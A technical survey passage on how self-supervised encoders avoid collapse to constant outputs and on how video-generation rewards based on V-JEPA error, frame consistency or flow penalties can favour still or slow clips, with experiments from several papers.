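For a positive weight below 1, the gradient is $w - \mu$, so training settles at $w = \mu$, or at 1 if $\mu$ is 1 or more. Even a small positive $\mu$ therefore keeps the weight away from zero. If the floor applied to the variance, $w^2$, instead, the loss would be $\mu + (0.5 - \mu)\,w^2$ for weights up to 1. Even with the penalty, the minimum would be at $w = 0$, where the encoder is constant, if $\mu$ were below 0.5. Bardes and colleagues chose the standard deviation for a related reason. The gradient of the variance shrinks as outputs approach their mean, and the encoder then collapses.

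Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove that VICReg's extra terms are strictly positive for a constant encoder, and conclude that a constant encoder is no longer a global minimum at any positive weight on those terms. They assume that training can also bring the agreement and prediction losses close to zero, which is impossible when the views differ by noise the encoder cannot remove. They also describe the gradient at a constant encoder as strictly positive, but they prove this only for the loss. When the encoder is exactly constant, every output equals the mean and the gradient of the standard deviation is zero. This hardly matters in practice, because a network starts with outputs that differ, and VICReg's floor on the standard deviation pushes them apart even when the differences are small.

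The floor alone would permit dimensional collapse, since an encoder could copy one varying quantity into every dimension. VICReg's other term therefore penalizes covariance between dimensions:

$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of dimensions $i$ and $j$ over the batch. If all $d$ dimensions hold the same quantity with variance 1, this term equals $d - 1$, or 8,191 for the 8,192 dimensions that Bardes and colleagues used.

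They took the idea of decorrelation from Barlow Twins, which works with correlations between the two views. If $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between dimension $i$ of one view and dimension $j$ of the other, its loss is

$$\sum_i (1 - R_{ii})^2 + \beta \sum_{i \neq j} R_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is lowest when each dimension agrees across views, and the second is lowest when different dimensions are uncorrelated. Correlations do not depend on scale, so shrinking the encoder's outputs does not lower the loss.

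### Prescribing the whole distribution

Means, variances and covariances leave much about a set of vectors open. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, go further and specify the entire distribution. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction, minimizes the worst-case error on later tasks that the designer cannot foresee. Their regularizer, SIGReg, pushes the encoder's outputs toward that shape in four steps:

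1. Draw a set of random directions.
2. Project every vector $z_j$ in the batch onto each direction $a$, which turns it into a single number $a^\top z_j$.
3. Compare the distribution of these numbers with a standard Gaussian.
4. Average the result over the directions.

The comparison uses characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by the average of $e^{\mathrm{i}tx}$ at each frequency $t$ (with $\mathrm{i} = \sqrt{-1}$). For a standard Gaussian this average is $e^{-t^2/2}$. With a weighting function $g(t)$, the score for direction $a$ is

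$$T(a) = n\int \Big|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,\mathrm{i}t\,a^\top z_j} - e^{-t^2/2}\,\Big|^2 g(t)\,dt$$

A theorem by Cramér and Wold shows that if the projections match in every direction, the full distributions match. For a constant encoder, the average has size 1 at every frequency, while the target at $t = 1$ is 0.61, so the score is positive. Balestriero and LeCun show that a cruder comparison, of only the mean and standard deviation along each direction, reproduces VICReg as the number of directions grows.

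The full loss gives SIGReg a weight of 0.05 by default and the agreement between views a weight of 0.95. In the one-weight example, a weak enough SIGReg term would leave the constant as the minimum, because SIGReg changes in proportion to $w^2$ near zero, as the variance does. An experiment by Giakoumoglou and colleagues is consistent with this. They combined a squared agreement loss with a version of SIGReg weighted one-twentieth as heavily, and the effective rank settled at 9.4 out of 256, compared with 87.5 when they replaced the squared loss with a contrastive one.

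### Balanced clusters and centering

SwAV prevents collapse by constraining the targets. It assigns the images in each batch to $M$ clusters, and the network has to predict one view's assignment $q$ from the other view. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, where $p$ is the prediction. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm adjusts the assignments until every cluster receives an equal share of the batch. If the encoder is constant, every image has the same representation, so the algorithm divides each image evenly among the clusters. The lowest possible loss is then $\log M$, which is 4.6 for 100 clusters, whereas the loss would be close to zero if the assignments were confident, balanced and predictable.

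DINO uses a looser form of balance. A teacher network gives each image a vector of scores $u$. Before turning these into target probabilities, DINO subtracts a running average $c$ of the teacher's past scores:

$$q = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{u - c}{\tau}\Big)$$

If the teacher's scores never change, $c$ converges to them, their difference becomes zero and the target is uniform. A constant output therefore gives a loss of $\log M$ here too, where $M$ is the number of target categories. But DINO treats the target as fixed when it updates the student network, so a student that also outputs uniform probabilities gets no gradient. Training can stall there even though the loss is far from its minimum. DINO counters this with a low temperature, which amplifies small differences between the teacher's scores. Giakoumoglou and colleagues accordingly class centering among the mechanisms that do not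 guarantee against collapse.

### Varied outputs that miss the point

An encoder can satisfy all these statistical conditions and still ignore the features that matter. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) demonstrates this with videos of a dot moving over background noise that differs between videos but stays fixed within each one. An encoder that ignores the dot and copies some of the noise values outputs the same vector for every frame of a video, so the predictor can reach zero loss by predicting no change. The copied values vary independently across videos, so they satisfy the variance floor and the covariance term. This solution also minimizes a contrastive loss in the limit of many negatives. If the noise is standard Gaussian, the outputs have exactly the distribution that SIGReg prescribes.

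The experiments supported this. They trained models on a million sequences of 17 frames each, then tested whether the dot's position could be read from the encoder's output. VICReg and SimCLR failed when the background was fixed, even with settings tuned for each noise level, and succeeded when it changed in every frame. A model trained to reconstruct the images succeeded with fixed noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. The decay rates in the linear example would suggest that VICReg and SimCLR fail on fixed backgrounds, since a feature that never differs between frames incurs no penalty. In these failures, the encoder's output differs between videos, so it is not a constant solution, but it does not change within a video as the dot moves.

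The researchers suggest feeding the network differences between frames, or optical flow, although this would discard useful backgrounds along with useless ones. They also propose adding a constraint to stop the output from staying constant over time.

*Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind spot that looks similar but has a different cause. The encoder in the earlier example failed to encode a moving dot that was visible in every frame, but here the missing information is velocity, which a single frame does not contain. A pendulum swinging left can look identical to one swinging right, so no encoder could recover the velocity from one frame. The paper examines LeWM, a JEPA trained with SIGReg to predict the vector for a single future frame after an action. In four benchmarks, linear classifiers and regressors could read positions from LeWM's vectors almost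 perfectly, with $R^2$ between 0.94 and 0.98, but did no better than chance on velocity.

This argument doesn't explain why they also could not read velocity linearly from three consecutive vectors, since three positions are in principle enough to calculate it. As a remedy, they added a separate code computed from differences between frames. This cut the final distance from the goal by 55% in a task that required stopping a pendulum at a target.

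### Remedies that only steer training

BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives, no variance floor and no prescribed distribution. A constant encoder gets the best possible loss under both methods, yet training usually produces useful encoders.

Both use a predictor on one side of the comparison and a stop-gradient on the other. The stop-gradient treats the target vector as fixed when computing the update, so training can lower the loss only by moving the prediction toward the target. When Chen and He added the stop-gradient alone to the network that had collapsed to 0.1% accuracy, accuracy rose to 67.7%. When they removed the predictor, accuracy fell back to 0.1%. With a random predictor that was never trained, accuracy was 1.5%, but this failure was different because the loss stayed high and training did not converge.

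The one-weight encoder shows why both parts are necessary. Let the predictor multiply its input by $p$, and let $\text{sg}$ mark the part that the update treats as fixed:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(p\,w x - \text{sg}(w x'))^2\big]$$

The covariance of the two views is 0.75, since each has variance 1 and their difference has variance 0.5. Following the gradient gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2p\,(0.75 - p)\,w$$

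With no predictor, $p$ is 1 and the weight decays as $e^{-0.5t}$, half as fast as before. Chen and He derive the same halving for SimSiam's symmetric loss, where a stop-gradient without a predictor leaves the direction of the update unchanged. If $p$ is 0.5, the weight grows. If $p$ is 0.75, which is the value that predicts best, the weight keeps whatever size it started with. Without the stop-gradient, the equation would be

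$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -2\,(p^2 - 1.5p + 1)\,w$$

The bracket is positive for every $p$, so the weight would always shrink. In all these cases the loss at $w = 0$ is zero. Yao and colleagues make the general point that the stop-gradient changes only the path training takes across the loss landscape, not the landscape itself.

Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, carried out this analysis for many dimensions at once. They set the predictor directly from the correlations among the encoder's outputs and split the outputs into independent directions, or eigenmodes. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, which is the predictor's multiplier in that direction and rises with the variance of the outputs there. For a squared loss with learning rate $\eta$, the output $z$ along the direction changes as follows:

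| Training set-up | Change in $z$ per unit of time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor and stop-gradient | $\eta\lambda(1-\lambda)\,z$ | grows if $\lambda < 1$, shrinks if $\lambda > 1$ |
| Predictor only | $-\eta(1-\lambda)^2\,z$ | shrinks toward zero |
| Stop-gradient only | $0$ | no learning |

When the outputs shrink, $\lambda$ falls below 1 and the outputs begin to grow again. This acts like a variance floor, although the loss contains no such term. With the cosine loss that most practical systems use, the eigenvalues move toward one another instead of toward 1. The analysis assumes linear networks and Gaussian inputs, and it averages away the differences between views. This is why it predicts no learning without a predictor, whereas the one-weight example and SimSiam both collapse without one.

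The constant output is still a fixed point, because the growth rate is zero at $\lambda = 0$. The rate is also very small near zero, so weak directions take a long time to recover. Halvagal and colleagues designed a loss that evens out the growth rates across directions.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem. In self-predictive learning, an agent learns a representation $\Phi$ of the states of its world by predicting the next state's representation from the current one:

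$$\lVert P(\Phi(x_t)) - \Phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

A constant $\Phi$ makes this zero. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023) contrast self-prediction with learning to predict rewards, where the environment supplies part of the target. They prove that if the predictor $P$ is always the best one for the current representation, and the target has a stop-gradient, then the matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes during training, so the vectors that make up the representation can rotate together but cannot shrink or merge. The one-weight encoder with $p = 0.75$ is the simplest case. In simulations of 100 random environments, removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made two initially perpendicular vectors begin to line up. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, and a real predictor is never exactly optimal.

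*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when a JEPA whose outputs are already close to zero will escape collapse. In its linear model, each direction has a driving force, which comes from what the views share, and a decay, which grows with the predictor's scale. A direction grows if the ratio of drive to decay is above 1 and collapses if it is below 1. For the one-weight encoder the ratio is $0.75/p$, so a smaller predictor scale makes escape easier. The researchers found the predicted boundary in more than 800 training configurations on tabular data. Their theory covers the start of training, and the zero state remains an equilibrium throughout.

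### What a slow teacher adds

BYOL computes its targets with a slow teacher, a copy of the encoder whose weights $\bar\theta$ follow the trained weights $\theta$ as a moving average:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

A typical value of $m$ is 0.996. I-JEPA, for images, and V-JEPA, for video, also use slow teachers, and developers have tried slow teachers on language models. Researchers also use V-JEPA as a reward for video generators.

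BYOL's developers first believed that the slow teacher prevented collapse, since accuracy without it was 0.3%. They later reached 66.9% without it by raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold. SimSiam also avoids collapse without a slow teacher. In the model of De Melo Costa and colleagues, the teacher's speed affects how fast a direction grows or collapses, but not which happens. Giakoumoglou and colleagues add that if the encoder converges to a constant, the teacher, which is its moving average, converges to the same constant and cannot reverse the collapse.

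A slow teacher can still improve an encoder that is already protected against collapse in another way. Using a contrastive loss and SIGReg, Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured 57.5% accuracy with a slow teacher and 55.0% with a stop-gradient alone. With neither a slow teacher nor a stop-gradient, the encoder collapsed early in training, then recovered and finished at 55.9%. SIGReg reversed the collapse, which a slow teacher could not have done.

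### The dispute over heuristics

The following table sorts the remedies by whether a constant encoder still minimizes the stated objective.

| Remedy | Examples | Loss of a constant encoder | Is the constant a minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agreement loss alone | 0, the lowest possible | Yes |
| Negative examples | SimCLR, MoCo | $\log(K+1)$ with $K$ negatives | No |
| Variance floor, decorrelation | VICReg | 49.5 with the published weights | No |
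| Prescribed distribution | LeJEPA | above 0 | No, if the term has enough weight |
| Balanced clusters | SwAV | $\log M$ with $M$ clusters | No |
| Centering | DINO | $\log M$ with $M$ categories | No, but training can rest there |
| Predictor, stop-gradient, slow teacher | BYOL, SimSiam | the lowest possible | Yes |

Balestriero and LeCun want to do without the devices in the last row, which they call heuristics. They compare the search for them to Whac-A-Mole, with designers adding one safeguard after another and hoping that no degenerate solution is left. They removed the predictor, the stop-gradient and the teacher from LeJEPA without causing collapse. About 50 network designs trained with LeJEPA on a ten-class subset of ImageNet all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. A loss that a constant encoder can minimize perfectly is a poor guide for choosing between models, but LeJEPA's training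 loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with accuracy on later tasks, so developers can use it to make that choice without labels.

Heuristics for preventing collapse can also fail on a new kind of data. In *T-JEPA*, Thimonier, De Melo Costa and colleagues (2024) trained a JEPA on tables of numbers and categories. The model had both a predictor and a slow teacher, but it still collapsed until they added an input token that carried no data and was never masked.

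Some results support the use of heuristics. In a comparison that Bardes and colleagues compiled for networks of the same design, BYOL's encoder reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, while those of VICReg and Barlow Twins both reached 73.2%. Heuristic methods are also better understood than they used to be. Halvagal and colleagues explain them as implicit variance regularization, and De Melo Costa and colleagues give a condition for escaping collapse that designers can use to set the predictor's initial scale. The condition depends on the predictor, the data and the masking, so changing any of them may mean checking it again.

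Explicit regularizers have weaknesses too. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested whether SIGReg can detect dimensional collapse. They built batches of 256 vectors with 64 dimensions, confined them to a 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. Used as a statistical test, SIGReg accepted all of these batches as isotropic Gaussian, along with 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions. Using more random directions did not help. In a batch of $n$ vectors, the measured variance along any direction fluctuates by chance, with a variance of about $2/n$, or 0.008 here. Confining the vectors to 48 dimensions makes the true variance differ between directions, with a variance of 0.010, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from noise. With batches of 1,024, SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional vectors.

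Das and Chaudhari also argue that LeJEPA's two terms conflict. The agreement term favours short vectors for ambiguous images, whose views are hard to match, while SIGReg favours an isotropic Gaussian, in which a vector's length is independent of its direction. They found that changing the weight on SIGReg changed LeJEPA's accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet by up to 7.7 percentage points, although Balestriero and LeCun describe performance as stable.

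SIGReg still penalizes the constant solution. Das and Chaudhari replace it with another explicit regularizer, PolarReg, rather than returning to stop-gradients. PolarReg controls the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them separately. On ImageNet, PolarReg matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs and finished 1.8 points higher.

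## Still video as the best-scoring video

A trained self-supervised network can be used to score another model's output. V-JEPA learns to predict the features of hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. Some developers of video generators use its prediction error as a penalty, because they expect a network trained on a great deal of real video to predict physically plausible clips with little error. During this use, V-JEPA's weights stay fixed and the video changes instead. A clip in which nothing happens may be the easiest to predict, and so receive the lowest penalty.

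### The encoder and the data exchange roles

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, give V-JEPA's training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x_{\text{masked}})) - \text{sg}(\bar{E}_\theta(x)) \rVert_1$$

where $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $P_\phi$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}_\theta$ is a slow teacher. The videos $x$ come from a fixed collection, so training can lower the loss only by changing the networks. If this training collapsed, the encoder would give every video the same features.

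To score a generated clip, Yuan and colleagues freeze the networks and slide a window along the clip. The encoder processes the first frames of the window, and the predictor estimates the features of the remaining frames, $\hat{z}_k$. The encoder then processes the whole window to obtain the actual features, $z_k$. The surprise is the average mismatch over all windows:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \big(1 - \cos(\hat{z}_k, z_k)\big)$$

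The reward, which they call WMReward, is high when this number is low.

A generator trained on this reward can't make the encoder constant, but it can produce still videos, in which every frame is the same. These videos can still differ from prompt to prompt. The stop-gradient and the slow teacher don't prevent still videos, because they only affect how V-JEPA's own weights change. A variance floor in the encoder's training wouldn't prevent them either, because it makes features differ between videos, and the frames within each video can still be identical.

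A still clip has zero surprise only if the network predicts no change, and networks trained on real video often predict movement. But uncertainty can still favour stillness. Suppose a cyclist at a fork in the training videos turns left (−1) 45% of the time, turns right (+1) 45% of the time and stops (0) 10% of the time. Predicting 0 gives an average absolute error of 0.9, and predicting either turn gives 1.0, so the best prediction is 0. A generated clip in which the cyclist stops then has an error of 0, while a clip with a turn has an error of 1, even though stopping was the rarest outcome.

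The same issue arose with the dark room, where Friston's answer works only if the agent's expectations do not adapt. A frozen V-JEPA's expectations are fixed, so whether a still clip gets the best score depends on what the network learned to expect, and experiments can test whether it does.

### Picking the least surprising clip

Yuan and colleagues use the reward without training the generator. For each input they generate 16 clips and keep the one with the lowest surprise. They can also use the gradient of the score to steer each clip toward lower surprise during generation.

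They tested this on PhysicsIQ, a benchmark that gives a generator the start of a real video and compares its continuation with the rest of that video. Most of the score depends on how well the moving regions overlap. With MAGI-1, a large open generator, the score rose from 55.2 to 60.3 when they picked the best of 16 clips, and to 62.0 when they also steered. Steering a single clip gave 55.0, so nearly all of the gain depended on having several clips to choose from. *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's competition entry, which scored 62.64.

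Freezing can't explain these gains, because a still clip has no moving region to overlap with the real one. The overlap between the moving regions, measured in both space and time, rose from 0.279 to 0.339.

The evidence is weaker for clips generated from text alone, which have no real continuation for comparison. For MAGI-1, steering and selection raised the consistency of the main subject from 94.4 to 96.5 and the smoothness of motion from 98.8 to 99.0. Both measures also tend to rise when a clip moves less, and Yuan and colleagues don't include the amount of motion among the six visual measures they report. The share of clips that an automated judge rated as matching their prompts fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. Clips that left out the requested action could explain this fall, but so could other mistakes, and human raters found no loss in prompt matching for MAGI-1.

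### A gate that discards still clips

In *PhysForce*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a generator on V-JEPA's prediction error. Their model takes an image and a force, such as a push at one point or a wind, and generates a video of what follows. They first trained it on simulated examples, then used reinforcement learning on 100 real videos without force labels to make the motion more plausible.

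A still background is easy to predict and could dominate the error, so the researchers weight each part of the video by how much it appears to be changing. If $e_i$ is the prediction error at position $i$ and $W_i \ge 0$ is its weight, the reward is, in simplified form,

$$R = -\,\frac{\sum_i W_i\, e_i}{\sum_i W_i + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If nothing in the clip changes and all the weights are zero, the fraction is $0/\epsilon$ and the reward is 0, the highest possible value. Rewards in the full training run were around −0.3. The formula therefore has an inert optimum whatever V-JEPA predicts for still video. Selective risk had the same weakness, since it too averages errors only over what the model attempted.

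Xu and colleagues reject clips whose weights are close to zero and add a "dynamic gate". The generator produces a group of six clips for each starting image. A clip can influence training only if it has between 60% and 150% of the motion that the model produced for that image before reinforcement learning. It must also pass thresholds for temporal stability and image quality. If fewer than two clips pass, training skips the group. Training used 110 of 184 groups up to the version they selected.

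The gate doesn't give still clips a low reward. It removes them from the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. The researchers tested its effect, and that of other parts of the method, on 357 cases with unfamiliar scenes:

| Version | Motion in the affected region (pixels per frame) | Clips with motion above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.063 | 90.8% |
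| Full method | 2.488 | 95.2% |
| Without the gate | 2.205 | 93.3% |
| Without the region weights | 1.540 | 83.2% |
| Without the real videos | 0.892 | 75.1% |

The gate increased motion, but even without it, motion ended above its starting level. If the ungated generator had learned to exploit the reward with still clips, it should also have earned a higher reward than the gated one, but its final reward was lower. This comparison gives little sign that the generator exploited the reward this way during the 55 updates, although Xu and colleagues present the gate as protection against reward hacking.

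Motion fell in only two versions, by 25% without region weights and by 57% without the real videos. Both versions kept the gate, but it checks only the clips generated during training, so it can't guarantee motion in response to a force in a new scene. The version without region weights is the closest test of plain prediction error as a training reward, and its result fits the researchers' concern that static backgrounds would dominate.

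### Does V-JEPA's error favour still clips?

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested the assumption directly in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They divided 192 simulated videos of physical interactions into 16-frame windows and made three still versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame throughout. They then compared the prediction errors of a version of V-JEPA 2 on the original and still windows.

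The still versions had higher average errors than the originals. In a typical video, about 84% of the windows had errors no higher than the average for their still versions. By this measure, a still clip scores worse than good motion, as one would predict from Friston's argument if the model expects activity.

When they computed the error, the encoder processed all 16 frames before the software selected the features for the predictor, so information about the target frames could reach the prediction. In the rewards used by Yuan and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, the predictor receives only the earlier frames.

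Another experiment by Hristov and colleagues avoids this leak. They simulated a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or a gap, and gave a larger version of V-JEPA 2 the first 12 of 48 frames. In one continuation the sphere stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other it kept falling. Stopping had the higher average error in both settings, which is right over a gap, where the sphere would have to hang in the air, but wrong over a platform, where falling means passing through a solid object. A generator rewarded for low error in this setting would learn to drop spheres through platforms, and so would fail by producing too much motion.

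A fixed error threshold for detecting impossible events wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones. In the 192 videos, shifting the colours of a whole clip slightly lowered its error, so a generator could also gain reward without changing any movement.

Given these results, we can't assume that a still clip always minimizes V-JEPA's error, but they don't rule out a loss of motion. The sphere was already moving in the frames given to the predictor, whereas a generator can produce a clip that is still from the start. The comparison also used well-simulated motion, and a weak generator's faulty motion may be harder to predict than either that or a still clip. In an earlier check of 273 windows, errors tended to be higher when more pixels changed, with a correlation of 0.60. A generator might therefore increase its reward by making its motion gentler, even if stopping completely would reduce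 it.

### A law of motion that zero velocity satisfies

The penalty that Le and colleagues use has a certain inert optimum, which follows from its algebra. Under constant acceleration $a$, velocity changes by the same amount in every interval $\Delta t$:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a\,\Delta t, \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the unknown acceleration and leaves $v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} = 0$. With optical flow $\varphi$ in place of velocity, the penalty is

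$$R = \lVert \varphi_{t+1} - 2\varphi_t + \varphi_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

This penalty is zero if the flow is zero in every frame, and it falls as motion shrinks toward zero. If an object moves 2, 4 and 7 pixels in successive frames, the penalty is $(7 - 8 + 2)^2 = 1$. At half the speed, the movements are 1, 2 and 3.5 pixels and the penalty is 0.25. Multiplying all motion by $s$ multiplies the penalty by $s^2$, just as shrinking a one-weight encoder lowers its agreement loss. Slowing any motion that has a nonzero penalty therefore lowers the penalty, even if the original speed was correct.

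Le and colleagues add a second term, which compares V-JEPA 2 features of the generated frames with those of a simulated clip. They call this term mass conservation, although it measures appearance. The simulated clip comes from outside the generator and contains a visible, moving object, so a generated clip in which the object vanishes doesn't match it. WMReward has no outside reference, because it compares a clip with a prediction made from the clip's own earlier frames.

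The average velocity in generated clips fell from 0.102 to 0.034 (67%) without the appearance term, and to 0.071 (30%) with it. Some of the smaller drop may come from correcting objects that moved too fast, but the velocity error doesn't show whether this is so, because it improved in both runs.

The collapsed generator, trained on the penalty alone, scored worse on that penalty than the generator trained with the appearance term. Its vertical residual fell, but its horizontal residual nearly doubled, bringing the total to 0.0013. The generator with the appearance term reached 0.0007, down from 0.0017 before this stage of training. A perfectly still clip would have scored zero, the best possible score, but training on the penalty alone did not reach it, even though it produced less motion than the other run.

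Most of the usual metrics did little to reveal the collapse. Across five of them, the average improvement was 8.10% for the collapsed generator and 9.75% for the full version. More than half of the collapsed generator's average came from acceleration error, which fell by 23.75%, compared with 8.46% for the full version. Without that metric, the gap is much wider, with average improvements of 4.2% for the collapsed generator and 10.1% for the full version.

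Acceleration error is probably misleading because of how the researchers compute it. They take the change in an object's position from frame to frame, then the change in that change, and divide by the square of the time between frames. At 16 frames per second, this multiplies any wobble in the position by 256. An object that barely moves has little wobble, so it can score a lower error than one that accelerates as it should but wobbles more.

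### A ladder from full motion to none

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often common video scores favour clips with less motion. It studies editing, in which a model changes an existing video according to an instruction. If the instruction is to change a walking man's coat, he should keep walking in the edited video.

The team took 120 edited clips, 15 from each of eight editing models, and made three altered copies of each clip without changing its length. The "hold-2" copy keeps every second frame and shows it twice. The "hold-4" copy keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times. The frozen copy repeats the first frame throughout. The capture rate is the share of cases in which an altered copy gets the highest score. Ranking the four versions at random would give a capture rate of 75%.

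| Score | Capture rate |
|---|---|
| Composite of appearance and temporal consistency | 97% |
| Composite without temporal consistency | 62% |
| VideoScore, a learned reward model | 80% |
| VideoReward, a learned reward model | 76% |
| VideoReward's score for motion quality | 98% |
| VideoReward's score for text alignment | 22% |

The overall scores from the two learned reward models perform close to chance, which suggests poor sensitivity more than a strong bias. The composite and the motion-quality score are consistently wrong. VideoReward's average motion-quality score was −0.65 for the originals and −0.13 for the frozen copies.

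Temporal consistency is the main reason the composite favours still video. One of its measures is the average similarity between neighbouring frames, which was 0.869 for the originals, 0.919 for hold-2, 0.950 for hold-4 and 1.000 for the frozen copies. In a hold-2 copy, about half of the neighbouring pairs are identical and have a similarity of 1, so the other pairs must average about 0.84, which is lower than in the originals. The repeated frames raised the overall average even though the remaining jumps between frames were larger.

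If a reward scores each frame as a separate image and averages the scores, a still video can get the highest possible score. The average can't exceed the score of the clip's best frame, so a clip that repeats that frame always does at least as well as the original.

A general-purpose model was better at judging completely still video. On a scale from 1 to 7, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the frozen copies of another set of edits an average of 3.71 and the originals 5.29. But it gave hold-2 copies 5.38 and hold-4 copies 5.29, no lower than the originals, and a developer who tested it only on frozen clips would have missed this weakness.

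Twenty-five human raters compared pairs of clips and chose the one that better carried out the instruction. They preferred the original to the hold-2 copy in 96% of votes, to the hold-4 copy in 98%, and to a clip whose motion came from a different video in every vote. In these comparisons, the composite matched the majority's choice 32% of the time and VideoReward's motion-quality score matched it 23% of the time. Guessing would match it about 50% of the time.

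The altered copies differ from the originals only in their motion, so choosing between them is easy. When judges compare ordinary generated clips, the one with more motion may also have more visible faults. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found a bias toward low motion in preference training. One remedy is DenseDPO, in which judges compare clips with matching motion.

### From a biased score to a still generator

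A score can rank still clips highest without leading a generator to produce them. Li and colleagues compared three ways of optimizing the composite score and found that the results depended on the method.

Motion did not decline noticeably when they chose the highest-scoring clip from several ordinary outputs. None of those outputs resembled a frozen clip, so the composite could not have favoured one. This is also a reason for caution about the results of Yuan and colleagues, since selecting among 16 clips optimizes a reward much less strongly than training does.

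Next, the researchers adjusted the noise from which a generator called UniVideo makes a clip. They first matched the clip's appearance to a reference, then changed the noise to improve only the temporal part of the score. Their measure of motion fell by 55%, while a standard measure of how well the frames match the text rose from 0.61 to 0.72. A developer tracking prompt matching would therefore have seen an improvement.

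Finally, they fine-tuned the generators' weights by sending the reward's gradient back through the last denoising step. The changes in motion were as follows:

| Reward | UniVideo, clips that began with real motion | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical flow | −35% | −88% |
| Li and colleagues' reward model | +1% | +9% |

The composite removed most of the motion from one generator and added motion to the other. A high capture rate is therefore a warning sign about a reward, but it can't predict what training will do to a particular generator.

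These tests are small, with eight clips for CogVideoX-2b and probably six for the UniVideo column. Li and colleagues report that their reward model beat the composite on every UniVideo clip with $p = 0.016$, the probability of six wins in six fair coin tosses. Over all the UniVideo clips, the composite reduced motion by 28%. The selected clips started with a lot of motion, but Li and colleagues' reward model left motion almost unchanged on the same clips, so the selection alone doesn't explain the drop.

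Motion collapse has also appeared outside tests designed to find it. Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator with 13.6 billion parameters, trained with a form of GRPO on several rewards. According to Li and colleagues, the LongCat team found that reward training could produce static clips and used the combination of rewards to counteract this. Meituan had also used optical flow to remove clips with very little motion from the earlier training data. That filter affects what the generator first learns to imitate, but it does not change which output a later reward scores highest. A reward for motion quality does not necessarily help either, as VideoReward's capture rate of 98% shows.

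### A reward model that detects lost motion

Li and colleagues then built their own reward model, starting from a vision-language model trained on human ratings of about 7,700 edits. To find out what it could detect, they fitted linear classifiers to its internal features. The classifiers distinguished originals from frozen copies with 96.2% accuracy, but from hold-2 and hold-4 copies with only 52.9%, close to chance. Further training on the altered copies raised detection of frozen clips from 57% to 73% but left detection of hold-2 at 47%.

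They therefore gave the network the differences between neighbouring frames as an additional input:

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

The $\tanh$ function limits the effect of very large changes. They trained the network with the Bradley–Terry loss to score each original above its hold-2, hold-4 and frozen copies. A network trained only on these pairs could learn to reward any movement, so they also trained it to score the original above copies with fabricated motion, made by shifting and rotating every frame at random. A third term kept the new model's scores for ordinary edits correlated with the starting model's scores.

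Each part had a separate effect when they removed it:

| Version | Prefers original to hold-2 | Prefers original to shaken copy | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reward model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without shaken copies | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the link to the earlier model | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The complete model had a capture rate of 0% on the 120 edits, with an upper confidence limit of 3.1%. Its correlation with human ratings was about the same as the composite's 0.55, so the gain in sensitivity to motion did not reduce general quality.

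However, the difference between repeated frames is exactly zero, so a network could learn to detect the zeros without learning anything about motion. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by testing three kinds of alteration that they had not used in training. One slows a clip to a fifth of its speed by blending neighbouring frames, which leaves no repeats. The model preferred the original in 95% of these cases, although blending can also leave visible traces. The fine-tuning results are better evidence, because fine-tuning could push the generator towards any clips that scored well, and its motion stayed close to the initial level.

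A simpler alternative is to keep the reward model unchanged and add a separate term for how well the motion matches the source video. This reduced the capture rate from 51% to 31%. In optimization, it increased motion instead of reducing it, by 12% in fine-tuning and by 52% when the researchers adjusted the noise. However, human ratings of the edits correlated with how closely the motion followed the source (0.40) and hardly at all with the amount of motion (−0.09).

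### What measures of motion miss

Most of these results depend on optical flow averaged over the image and the clip. A completely still clip scores zero, so researchers can detect it from the average.

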